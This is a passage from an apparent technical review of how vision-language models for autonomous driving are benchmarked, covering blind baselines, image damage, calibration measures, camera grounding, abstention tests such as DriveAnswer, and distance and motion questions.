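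It is better to use the same zero point for every model, the highest score any method reaches without the images. Here that is GPT-4o's 59.5%, which gives Qwen2-VL-72B a corrected score of about 1%. Qwen2-VL-72B's large drop on black images suggests that it uses the pictures, but it gets hardly more questions right with them than GPT-4o gets without them.

A text-only model trained on the dataset's own questions may be the best at guessing answers without images, because it has learned the dataset's patterns. Qian and colleagues' question-only model, for example, got 53.4% on nuScenes-QA. A general model that has never seen the dataset would probably score lower without images, so using only its score would underestimate how guessable the questions are.

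### Damaged images

Removing the images is a crude test, since real cameras produce poor images more often than none at all. DriveBench simulates bright light, darkness, snow, fog, rain, water on the lens, lens obstructions, failed cameras, lost frames, distorted colours, two kinds of blur and three kinds of transmission error.

People's accuracy on the perception questions fell from 93.3% to an average of 60.9% across the 15 kinds of image damage, while GPT-4o's fell only from 59.0% to 56.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy may have dropped so little because the damage didn't hide anything needed to answer the questions, because the model is good at reading poor images, or because it didn't rely on the images in the first place.

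The human results help rule out the first explanation, and the blind baseline helps choose between the other two. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 58.5% in snow, 29.5% when frames were missing and 23.5% with black images. That pattern fits a model that uses the images and can still interpret them in snow. GPT-4o scored about the same in snow and with black images, so its steady score in snow isn't evidence that it can interpret snowy images.

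In fog, people got only 5 of 15 questions right, while GPT-4o scored 61.0%. Answering "going ahead" every time would get half of the full set right, but people who don't know this and can't see the car have no reason to prefer that answer. GPT-4o's lead in fog probably comes more from a tendency to answer "going ahead" than from better vision.

Guesses about damaged images can match the reference answer. In a DriveBench example with simulated water on the lenses, several models listed traffic lights and pedestrians that were not visible in the images. The reference answer for the undamaged images includes a red light and a person on a bicycle, so a judge that compares only the texts might give the models credit for the traffic light.

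Damaging an image can also add a false clue. When a program added motion blur to the images, GPT-4o tended to answer that the ego vehicle was driving fast. The model did use the image here, and its answer would often be sensible if the blur came from a real camera.

The team also tested four models on a second dataset, using an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted driving actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that the model predicts. Damaging the images again made little difference to most of the scores, but removing them lowered three of the four, for example from 29.1 to 15.4 for Phi-3.5. A model's score can therefore depend on the images but change little when they are damaged.

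### Whether models notice the damage

Xie and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether a model that answers confidently about a badly damaged image has failed to detect the damage or has detected it and answered anyway.

They first named the image damage in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy on the perception questions then fell by an average of 8 points for GPT-4o and almost 20 for LLaVA-NeXT. Some answers now said it was impossible to determine how the object was moving. Exact match counts such answers as wrong, although they may be the best available for a badly damaged image.

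The team takes this to mean that the models are aware of the damage but mention it only when prompted. A simpler explanation is that a model told about a camera failure becomes more cautious whether or not it can see the failure. A prompt naming a kind of damage that is absent from the image would distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as much, the wording would be the cause.

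The second test avoids this problem by asking the model to name the damage itself. Qwen2-VL-72B got 52.1% right on average, GPT-4o 40.4% and DriveLM's model 18.2%. The larger LLaVA-1.5 identified blur in 79.8% of cases, yet it was one of the two models that answered "going ahead" to every perception question. Evidently, a model can get information from an image and still not use it when answering a question about traffic.

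### Swapping the images

The tester can also keep the question but replace the images with those from another drive. This avoids some of the difficulties with black and damaged images, because every image is still a normal road scene. Random swaps are easy to make, but their results are hard to interpret because the new scene may have no object at the position given in the question, or may happen to have the same right answer.

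A better method is to search the labels for pairs of frames. If one question is about a car going ahead at a certain position in the front camera's view, the tester looks for another frame with a car turning at nearly the same position. The wording of the two questions is identical, so a model needs the image to tell which answer is right. A model that relies on the text will give the same answer twice and get exactly one right.

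The tester should therefore award a point only if both answers in a pair are correct. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 0%, and one that guesses randomly among three options scores about 11%. People should check every pair, because a still image may not show that the second car is turning. Some answers are also rare, which limits the number of pairs. For example, only 171 steering answers in the DriveLM validation data are anything other than "going straight".

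### Objections to the result

The filter that Xie and colleagues based on GPT-4o's results may understate how much other models benefit from the images. Many of the rejected items showed turning cars that GPT-4o had said were "going ahead". It would probably have given the same answer without the images, so keeping these items would have lowered its scores both with and without images and left the difference between them much the same. But a model that could spot a faint indicator light would have shown a benefit from the images on these items.

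All 12 models also date from 2024 or earlier, and today's leading models are several generations ahead, so the results don't show that current systems ignore the images. The findings about the questions are still relevant, because half of the answers are still "going ahead" and the coordinates still give clues to any model that reads them. A stronger model may well guess better without the images, so it needs its own blind baseline.

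Another objection is that a black image is an unnatural input, so models may react to it in ways that have little to do with ordinary guessing. Xie and colleagues' own data support this. DriveLM's model scored 90.7% on the original perception questions when they set the visual features to zero, but only 64.9% when they used black pixels, although both methods remove all information about the scene. A tester should try more than one way of removing the images and use the highest score as the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues avoid black images by withholding only the views or moments that a question requires.

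The most fundamental objection is that good drivers also guess from experience. Most cars go straight on, so a driver who can barely see a car in fog is right to expect that it will. A test that rewarded only answers based on the current image would penalise knowledge that makes people better drivers.

This is a good reason not to treat every correct guess as a failure. But when the picture is clear, the model should rely on what it shows over prior knowledge. If a car is visibly turning across the ego vehicle's path, the model should recognize the turn even though most cars go straight, and such rare cases are the ones that cause accidents. Accuracy on turning cars in clear images is therefore more informative than total accuracy. When the picture is poor, the model may still give the most likely answer, but its confidence should fall.

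### Newer models and their confidence

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, tested whether models' confidence falls when images are degraded. It covered five models with up to about 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and two driving models, DriveFusionQA-4B and Alpamayo-1.5. Most are newer than the models in DriveBench, but none is among the strongest of 2026. The team added glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens to images from four datasets, then compared four measures.

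Accuracy is the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The usual method sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, its ECE is 30 points.

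The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. On the percentage scale that the team uses, a program that always stated 50% confidence would score 25.

The fourth measure shows whether a model is less certain when it is wrong. The method, called VAUQ, starts with the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many possible answers. A model that guesses from habit can have low entropy, so VAUQ also estimates how much the most important parts of the image contributed to the answer. The team then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 100% means perfect separation,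 and 50% is equivalent to chance.

On 1,000 of the French driving-theory questions from DrivingVQA, no model's accuracy fell by more than 2.2 points under any kind of image damage, and DriveFusionQA improved slightly. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. The AUROC stayed between 48.7% and 57.3%, and every Brier score was above 25, even with clean images.

DriveFusionQA shows why one measure of confidence isn't enough. It had the lowest ECE on the clean theory questions, 13.5, which means its confidence matched its accuracy most closely on average. But its AUROC was 49.0%, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

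Damaging the images had a larger effect on 1,117 questions from nuScenes-QA, which are about individual objects, their number and their positions. Glare caused the largest drops for three of the models. Each cell in the table gives the result for clean images, then for images with glare, both in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 47.5 → 60.0 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
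| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 51.7 → 60.1 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 30.6 → 40.6 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 29.4 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 27.2 → 28.5 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

If Qwen3.5 was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. On that assumption, its average confidence was 91.6% with clean images and 92.9% with glare, even though glare lowered its accuracy by almost 13 points. The same calculation for Gemma4 gives about 93% in both cases.

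With glare, DriveFusionQA's AUROC fell by almost 7 points, which means that its uncertainty became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. A tester who looked only at accuracy and ECE could miss this, because both improved slightly. Alpamayo showed the opposite pattern with patches on the lens, as its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.6% while its AUROC rose from 51.7% to 60.5%.

The other two datasets add little evidence. On STRIDE-QA, which requires estimates of distance and direction, the models scored only 8.9% to 18.1% with clean images, so their scores could not fall much. Open Spatial Reasoning has just 50 questions, so Qwen3.5's apparent improvement from 42% to 50% with glare is a difference of four answers.

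The team concludes that models can still make some use of damaged images, a milder conclusion than DriveBench's. The losses on nuScenes questions support this, since glare could hardly lower a model's accuracy if the images had no influence. The theory questions are harder to interpret because the study has neither a blind baseline nor human answers. GPT-4o lost 26 points on DrivingVQA when Corbière and colleagues removed the photographs, so the photographs matter for those questions. Large signs and vehicles may remain recognisable despite the damage. The small models may also have relied more on the wording of the options than GPT-4o did, which could be tested by running them without the photographs.

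The study also tested Visual Evidence Augmentation, a method for making the models attend more to the images. It uses a model's attention to find the relevant parts of the picture and emphasises them before the model answers. On clean images, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 points on the theory questions and 8.0 on the nuScenes questions, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 4.0 on the nuScenes questions. Alpamayo's ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse on the theory questions as its accuracy improved. The method usually added less than a second per question, but on STRIDE-QA it added up to three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres.

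## Checking that the model found the evidence and notices when it is missing

Replacing every image with a black one shows whether a model's answers depend on the images at all, but not whether they depend on the right part, such as the visible shoulder of a pedestrian behind a van. Missing evidence is also much easier to notice in this test than on a real road, where a lorry may block one side camera while the other five views look normal.

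Two 2026 benchmarks allow finer tests. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* requires the model to identify which camera captured the evidence. DriveAnswer withholds only the evidence a question needs and checks whether the model stops answering.

### Naming the camera

*Where Does the Answer Come From?* (June 2026) has 122 questions from 73 nuScenes scenes. The researchers searched the labels for events such as a pedestrian crossing a vehicle's path, hard braking or a car cutting in. A program projected the 3D box of the road user involved into each camera's image to propose a view, and annotators checked all six views. They kept a question only if one view gave the most direct evidence or if no view gave enough. The questions ask why a risk exists, what would happen if something were different, or what a road user will do next.

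Each model does three tasks:

- View selection: it gets all six views and names the camera with the evidence, or says that none has it.
- Answering from the right view: it gets only the correct image and answers the question.
- Joint prediction: it gets all six views, names the camera and answers, and scores only if both are right.

The table gives the multiple-choice results in percent. The "Product" column is the product of the first two scores, and the next column shows how often a model got both tasks right when it did them in separate runs.

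| Model | View selection | Answer from right view | Product | Both right, separate runs | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 79.5 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 67.3 | 73.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemini | 74.1 | 89.3 | 66.2 | 73.8 | 68.8 |
| InternVL3 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6 | 66.4 | 40.9 | 45.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6 | 78.7 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

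For every model, the product is within 3 points of the joint score. This suggests that the joint score reflects two skills, finding the camera and reading the image, and that combining them doesn't lower the score further. Each model loses more points on finding the camera than on answering.

However, the multiplication assumes that the two kinds of error occur independently. Questions that are hard in one task tend to be hard in the other, so Claude got both right on 97 of the 122 questions in separate runs, more than the product predicts. Compared with the share of questions they got right in both separate runs, Claude and GPT-5.4 each scored about 6 points lower when doing both tasks at once. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the overlap in errors and the added difficulty of working from six images roughly cancel out.

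The match also can't show that the answer came from the named camera, because a model that answered from something else could produce the same product. To find out, a tester needs to know how often the model answers correctly when it names the wrong camera. The paper counts 192 such cases among 732, but it combines the camera named in one run with the answer from another, in which the model was given the right image. These cases therefore show only that a model can read an image it failed to pick out, though the paper takes them as a sign of shortcuts.

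For a later competition on the same benchmark, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks*, tested GPT-5.6 on 59 of the questions in a single run. It answered 54 correctly and named the right camera for 44. It answered 42 of those 44 correctly, but also 12 of the 15 for which it named the wrong camera. In those 12 cases, it may have used the right camera's view but named another camera, or it may not have needed the evidence in the designated view.

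An experiment with missing cameras supports the second explanation for many questions. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, divided the six cameras into two sets of three and tested ten models on 55 of the questions. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 52 correctly with all six cameras, 47 with one set and 50 with the other. For 52 of the questions, exactly one set contained the designated camera. Even if all 13 of the model's errors with three cameras occurred when the designated camera was missing, it would still have answered 39 of these 52 questions (75%) correctly without that camera, three times the rate of random guessing. Every model was more accurate with the set that contained the designated camera, typically by 28 points, but a correct answer is still weak evidence that a model found that camera.

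### The front camera as a default

Camera scores need a majority baseline too. In the competition, the organisers' baseline named the right camera for 46 of the 59 questions, two more than GPT-5.6. But the baseline's balanced accuracy was 16.67%, or one sixth, which is consistent with naming the same camera every time. GPT-5.6 reached 65.82%, so it was much better at finding evidence in the cameras that were less often the right answer.

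The default is probably the front camera. In the original benchmark, the evidence for 88 of the 122 questions is in what the paper calls the front region. Claude found the right view for 96.6% of these questions, but for only 46.2% of those with evidence at the side.

Wang, Hu and colleagues raised the number of correctly chosen cameras from 44 to 51 by having several models review GPT-5.6's choices in turn. Balanced accuracy rose only from 65.82% to 65.94%, so most of the gain came from cameras that were already common answers. The last review also used the known answers to other questions about the same scenes, which a car on a new street wouldn't have.

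Some of the cameras marked "wrong" are debatable. In one of the team's examples, a parked red car is most prominent in the front-right view, but the official answer is the front view, which better shows how the car narrows the lane. The original benchmark's prompt includes an instruction to prefer the view that most clearly shows the key object, action or constraint, which makes front-right a reasonable choice. A benchmark builder could accept any view that is enough on its own to answer the question, and use the single-camera format only when just one view is enough.

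Models did worst on the few questions for which no camera showed the evidence. Claude and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised one in six of these questions, and the other four models recognised none. Javadov and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models whether three cameras were enough. Restoring the other three typically changed 28.7% of a model's answers, but the models had predicted a change in only 1.8% of cases.

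### The same question with and without enough evidence

DriveAnswer, released in November 2026, tests this weakness on a larger scale. Nguyen and colleagues made two versions of each of its 20,151 questions. The model should answer the full ("strong") version and abstain on the reduced ("weak") version, which lacks a view or moment needed to justify the answer. None of the images are blurred or altered.

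The construction depends on evidence units, the separate pieces of visual support that an answer requires. For the question "Is the pedestrian beside the van moving?", one unit is a view in which the model can identify the pedestrian, and another is a later view of the same person that shows whether their position has changed. Each unit gets one of four labels: supported, partial, ambiguous or unavailable. If $R_q$ is the set of units that question $q$ requires, a set of images $c$ is sufficient only when all of them are supported:

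$$\text{sufficient}(q,c) = 1 \iff \text{support}(e,c) = \text{supported} \;\text{ for every } e \in R_q$$

One clear picture of the pedestrian meets only the first requirement.

To keep what is true apart from what the cameras show, the team built the data in four layers:

1. A description of the scene, with its objects, moments and camera images, made before any question exists.
2. A hidden graph of verified facts, such as that the pedestrian is moving. The reference answers come from this graph.
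3. A record of which images might show each fact, with notes on occlusion, objects cut off at the edge and views from other cameras.
4. The question itself, with its evidence units and its full and reduced sets of images.

If the van hid a labelled pedestrian from every camera, the second layer would still include the pedestrian, but the third would have no image to support an answer. This guards against reference answers based only on lidar points.

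A reviewer checked 120 questions, 20 from each of the six main types. The reviewer agreed that the full version was sufficient in 117 cases and that the reduced version was insufficient in 117. The reviewer found it clear which object the question referred to in 111 cases.

### What the scores measure

The table describes DriveAnswer's measures and gives results in percent for two models that were not trained on the benchmark. The last five measures concern the boxes that a model draws around the relevant objects.

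| Measure | What it counts | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong accuracy | Correct answers to full versions | 67.31 | 54.81 |
| Weak abstention | Abstentions on reduced versions | 69.47 | 49.26 |
| Pair success | Questions with both of these right | 44.35 | 17.42 |
| Unsupported commitment | Answers given to reduced versions | 30.42 | 50.74 |
| Unnecessary abstention | Abstentions on full versions | 6.54 | 11.77 |
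| Presence | Correct statements about whether an object is in the images | 88.98 | 84.22 |
| IoU@0.5 | Boxes that overlap the reference box enough | 61.92 | 68.10 |
| Joint@0.5 | Objects with both presence and location right | 60.43 | 62.08 |
| All-G@0.5 | Questions with every required object right | 43.18 | 47.42 |
| JAGS@0.5 | Questions that also have pair success | 21.55 | 7.49 |

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is the area that the model's box $P$ shares with the reference box $R$, divided by the total area the two cover:

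$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap R)}{\text{area}(P \cup R)}$$

A box of the right size passes at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5 if it is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width.

The pair score shows much more than the separate scores for answering and abstaining. If Qwen3-VL-8B's success at answering were unrelated to its success at abstaining, it would get 54.81% × 49.26% = 27.0% of the pairs right, but it got only 17.42%. This is because it tends to answer some types of question and abstain on others, whatever the images show. On motion questions, it answered 83.23% of the full versions correctly but abstained on only 1.71% of the reduced ones, whereas on spatial questions it abstained on 92.17% of the reduced versions but answered only 31.22% of the full ones correctly. The overall abstention rate of 49% could therefore mislead a tester into thinking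 that the model notices missing evidence about half the time.

The motion questions show the problem most clearly. Qwen3-VL-8B got 12 of 1,109 pairs right (1.08%). Gemma got 76.28% of the full versions right, but only 33.90% of the pairs. In the reduced version, the object can still be in plain view, and a model can guess that a car is stationary because it is in a parking bay. Many such guesses may be correct. DriveAnswer counts them all as failures, correct or not, so its results can't separate sensible inferences from wild guesses.

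Two of the six question types ask whether another camera or a nearby moment makes it possible to identify an object that one image doesn't show well enough. Their results should be interpreted separately, because these questions test only whether the model answers or abstains, not what it sees in the images. For all five models that the team tested without training, correct answers and unnecessary abstentions on the full versions add up to 100%, so every answer other than an abstention counted as correct.

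### Pointing to the right region

Drawing a box is a more precise test than naming a camera, and it reveals errors that answers alone don't. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.42% on finding every required object, against Gemma's 43.18%, but was far worse at deciding when to answer. Three other models, InternVL3.5-8B, Molmo2-ER and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, usually reported correctly whether an object was present but placed fewer than 1% of their boxes correctly. They may have failed to locate the objects or been unable to write coordinates in the required form.

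The all-or-nothing standard is also harder to meet as the number of objects grows. Without training, Gemma located every object in 48.70% of the questions with two targets but in 8.50% of those with four. No model, trained or untrained, located every object in any of the 56 questions with six or more.

Even a perfect box doesn't prove that the model based its answer on it. In DriveAnswer, the model draws its boxes in response to a separate request, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating them as the cause of the answer. Asking for coordinates within the reasoning would not necessarily solve this. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models that write coordinates while they reason about general images. As soon as a model wrote a coordinate, the team replaced it with a random one and let the model continue from there. Accuracy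 on two spatial benchmarks and one perception benchmark changed by less than a point. On a counting benchmark, two of the models lost about 3 points, so the coordinates had some use there.

To test whether an answer depends on a region, a tester has to paint out that region and, in a separate run, an equally large patch elsewhere, because any edit may change the answer. In Oh and Lee's masking test, both kinds of edit changed decisions about equally often. Without the second edit, the changes could have been mistaken for evidence that the decisions depended on the region.

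### What the trained models learned

Training on DriveAnswer made a dramatic difference. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,215 pairs from other scenes. In the first stage, the models learned to give the answer $z$ for the full version $X^+$ and to abstain on the reduced version $X^-$. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{CE}(f(X^+), z) + \text{CE}(f(X^-), \text{abstain})\right],$$

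where CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the model gives the desired output less probability. Two more versions added training on boxes, and then a direct comparison between the two halves of each pair. The table shows Gemma's results in percent.

| Training | Pair success | Answers without evidence | Objects located | Full standard (JAGS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.35 | 30.42 | 60.43 | 21.55 |
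| Answer or abstain | 81.20 | 0.42 | 59.75 | 42.79 |
| With boxes added | 82.05 | 0.64 | 84.41 | 62.37 |
| With pair comparison added | 82.44 | 0.60 | 84.87 | 63.29 |

Qwen3-VL-8B's pair success rose from 17.42% to 82.86% after the first kind of training. On motion questions, it went from 1.08% to 89.09%.

The models could have reached these scores by learning to judge evidence or by learning what a reduced version looks like. The input lists the camera and time of each image, and a reduced version often has fewer views or moments. A model can lower its penalty by using any difference between the two versions, including the number of images.

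Several results fit this simpler explanation. After the first kind of training, both models abstained on every reduced version in four of the six question types: motion, change over time and the two about recovering a missing object. All four depend on an extra moment or view. But on questions about change over time, Gemma answered only 52.74% of the full versions correctly. On questions about recovering an object from another camera, it got 100% of the pairs right but located all the required objects in only 15.42% of them. Across all types, it became no better at locating objects as it learned to abstain.

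The number of images is sometimes a good reason to abstain. One still image usually can't show whether a pedestrian is walking, and a model can correctly abstain for this reason without being good at measuring movement. But on these items, a model that checks for evidence of movement and a model that only counts images give the same response. They differ when, for example, they get images from five moments but the van hides the pedestrian in four of them, because only the first model would abstain.

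The paper's appendices contain checks for shortcuts, but none is conclusive. One tests whether models could succeed just by noticing that an object has disappeared. All the objects are still visible in 60.3% of the reduced versions, and a rule based on visibility alone gets at most 43.89% of the pairs right, even with access to the hidden labels. Missing objects therefore can't fully explain scores above 80%, though missing frames still might.

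In another check, the team removed the images but kept the question, the allowed answers and the list of cameras and times. Untrained Gemma abstained on 2,884 of the 2,991 full versions in the complete test set, and its pair success was 3.08%. So the text alone doesn't reveal the answers to a model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark. But a trained model could have learned that a short list of images means "abstain", and the team did not repeat the check on the trained models.

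In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) looked for such leaks by training small classifiers to predict whether a question was answerable from the question alone or the image alone. On parts of two earlier abstention benchmarks, the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. The makers of one benchmark had created unanswerable questions by blanking out table cells, so an empty cell revealed that the question was unanswerable. In DriveAnswer, the wording can't reveal this because the answerable and unanswerable versions use the same question, but nobody has trained such a classifier on its lists of cameras and times.

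Two further tests would be easy to add. The first would remove a view that the question doesn't need, and a model that judges evidence should still answer. The second would keep the number of images the same but replace the useful ones with frames in which something blocks the view. Much of the material already exists, because the team checked while building the benchmark that removing irrelevant context leaves the evidence sufficient. Without such results, pair success above 80% is evidence that the models learned when DriveAnswer requires them to abstain, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a blocked camera on the road.

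### Whether a moving car should abstain

A question-answering model can respond "I don't know", but a driving system still needs an action because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres each second.

Abstention is awkward to apply to DriveAnswer's separate set of decision questions, whose reference answers are "proceed", "slow" and "stop". These answers come from rules about how road users moved, with fixed thresholds such as 8 metres for stopping and 20 metres for slowing. The reduced version of each question keeps all six camera views from one moment but removes the other moments, and the model should then abstain. Gemma, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-ER never abstained, so each got none of the 161 pairs right.

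This is too harsh as a judgement on driving. Slowing down may be the best response to a single worrying picture. The full version also includes moments after the decision point, which no driver could have seen in time. Nguyen and colleagues say the questions test judgement in hindsight, not live driving.

The trained models' scores on this set are also easy to match. "Slow" is the correct answer to 124 of the 161 full versions. A program that answered "slow" whenever it received several moments and abstained whenever it received one would get 77.0% of the pairs right, compared with between 63.35% and 76.40% for the trained models.

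For choosing an action, a probability is more useful than an abstention. Let $p$ be the chance that someone is about to step out from behind the van, $H$ the harm of carrying on if they do, and $S$ the cost of slowing down for nothing. Slowing down is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)S, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{S}{S+H}.$$

If $H$ is 1,000 times $S$, the car should slow down once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. A model that abstains because it can't see behind the van gives the planner no way to distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 10% risk.

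Abstention is still useful as a signal inside the system, where it could make the car check another camera, slow down or wait for the next frame. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres in the half-second between two nuScenes keyframes. Waiting that long may be acceptable when the van is 60 metres away but not when it is 10 metres away. A driving test should therefore record what the car does after the model abstains and how long it takes to get the missing evidence.

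A model has to signal that evidence is missing without being reminded to. DriveAnswer lists "abstain" among the allowed responses, which makes it easier to choose. He and Chen tested the effect of this kind of prompting with questions about everyday photographs. Three closed models recognised 94.9% of the unanswerable questions when asked directly whether the image was sufficient, but abstained on only 16.3% when simply asked the question.

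Prompting also has a drawback, since the same models then accepted only 68.4% of the answerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found a similar trade-off in general image questions, where no system scored above 65% on both answerable and unanswerable ones. A car that braked at every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, so studies should always report unnecessary abstentions alongside pair success.

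## Testing distance, motion and change over time

To overtake a cyclist safely, a driver has to judge how far away the cyclist is, in which direction, and how fast both are moving. As the car passes, the driver also has to recognize that the cyclist in the side mirror is the one who was just in front. A model can name the objects in a picture without any of these abilities. Benchmark builders test them with questions whose answers they usually calculate from 3D labels, and one team has tried to read object positions directly from a model's internal features.

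### Calculating the right answer

Ishihara, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDE-QA*, used 100 hours of driving in Tokyo. Their programs drew a 3D box around each object from lidar and camera data and tracked it from frame to frame, whereas ScenePilot-4K's distances come from video alone. If the centre of a box is $x$ metres ahead of the ego vehicle and $y$ metres to its left, its distance and heading are

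$$d = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y, x).$$

A heading of 0 degrees is straight ahead, and headings to the right are negative. An object's speed is the distance its box moves between frames, divided by the time between them.

Suppose the cyclist is 12 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres to its right. The distance is 12.4 metres and the heading is −14 degrees. If both travel straight ahead, the cyclist at 4 metres per second and the car at 10, the cyclist will be 6.7 metres away at −27 degrees after one second. After two seconds, the cyclist will be 3 metres away, directly to the car's right.

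In the test, the model gets four frames from the front camera, covering 1.5 seconds, with the target marked in each. It has to state where the target is now and where it will be one, two and three seconds later. With hats marking the model's estimates, a position counts as right only if

$$|\hat d - d| < 0.25\,d \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat\theta - \theta| < 10^\circ.$$

For the cyclist's present position, this accepts any distance from 9.3 to 15.5 metres and any heading from −24 to −4 degrees.

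Ishihara and colleagues based the 10-degree tolerance on the width of a lane. At 10 metres, 10 degrees to either side covers 3.5 metres in all, the width of a standard lane. At 40 metres it covers 14 metres, so a model can place a car in the wrong lane and still have its answer marked correct.

The labels contain errors too. On 100 hand-labelled scenes, the automatic boxes were off by an average of 14 centimetres, which hardly matters, but their speeds were off by an average of 1.28 metres per second. A speed answer has to be within 20% of the label, and for speeds below 6.4 metres per second (23 km/h), that margin is smaller than the average error. If the speeds in the questions are equally inaccurate, a model that judged a slow cyclist's speed perfectly could often be marked wrong.

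The table shows how often models got the position right, in percent.

| Model | Now | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on STRIDE-QA | 96.3 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 28.4 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on present headings from 1.0% to 96.3%, probably in part by teaching the model what the question means. Before training, the model correctly predicted 21.5% of headings one second ahead. Predicting a future heading cannot be easier than reading the present one from the current picture, so the model had probably misunderstood the question about the present.

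The fall from 96.3% to 46.2% is better evidence of a real weakness. In 266 of the 409 test scenes, the target leaves the front camera's view within three seconds, as the cyclist does, and the trained model's accuracy fell most sharply in these scenes. Ishihara and colleagues conclude that models need several cameras, but the target is still in the front view when the model answers. No camera shows where it will be later, so the model has to work that out from the relative speeds. A program that assumed constant speeds would have been a useful comparison, but the team tested only vision-language models.

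### Answers that need no measuring

A 25% tolerance is much easier to meet for some quantities than for others. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used it for numerical questions that a program generated from the nuScenes boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the length of objects right in 82.8% of cases but the distance between objects in only 13.4%. Knowing how long vehicles usually are could explain the high score, whereas the gap between two cars has no typical value. A model that always answered 4.5 metres would be right for every vehicle between 3.6 and 6 metres long.

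When asked which of two objects was in front, all six models scored between 49.9% and 50.8%, no better than chance. The models were small, and none is recent.

A model can also score too far below chance for poor vision alone to explain the result. *SURDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested six spatial skills with 9,250 nuScenes questions. When choosing the range of distances in which an object lay, GPT-4o scored 2.49%, compared with 34.27% for random guessing. As with the lowest scores on DriveBench, the form of the replies may be to blame, since *SURDS* required a strictly defined format.

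Newer small models score higher on SURDS. In the comparison from *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, the general model Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.95, while the best existing model tested by Guo and colleagues had scored 35.71. Training on driving data raised Qwen3.5-4B's score to 66.13, but that data included questions from the SURDS training set.

On Ego3D-Bench, which is not among the listed training sets, the error in estimated distances fell from 13.17 to 7.78 metres, but accuracy on multiple-choice spatial questions slipped from 62.82% to 60.98%. The distance error is the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large mistakes extra weight. The Qwen team attributes the improvement to cues of known size, such as the spacing of parked cars or lane markings, rather than to precise geometry inside the model. In one example, the model used such cues to estimate a distance of 22 metres, when the true distance was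 22.93 metres. People judge distances in much the same way, but the method gives wrong estimates where the cars or markings are unusually spaced.

### Which frames help a model see change

A single frame shows a car's position, but measuring its speed takes two frames and detecting a change in speed takes three. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) tested how much models benefit from additional frames. Their framework, VENUSS, extracts frames from driving videos and pairs each sequence with seven multiple-choice questions. They ran more than 25 models on over 2,600 scenarios from CoVLA, a set of captioned driving clips.

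The team varied one property of the input at a time:

| Property | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160×90 to 1920×1080 pixels | Little gain beyond medium resolution |
| Number of frames | 1 to 10 | 31.5% better with 3 or 4 frames than with 1, then level |
| Time between frames | 0.1 to 1 second | 59.2% accuracy at 1 second, 50.7% at 0.2 |
| Layout | Every grid of up to 10 frames | Rows better than squares |
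| Presentation | One collage, or separate images | Collage 6.0% better |

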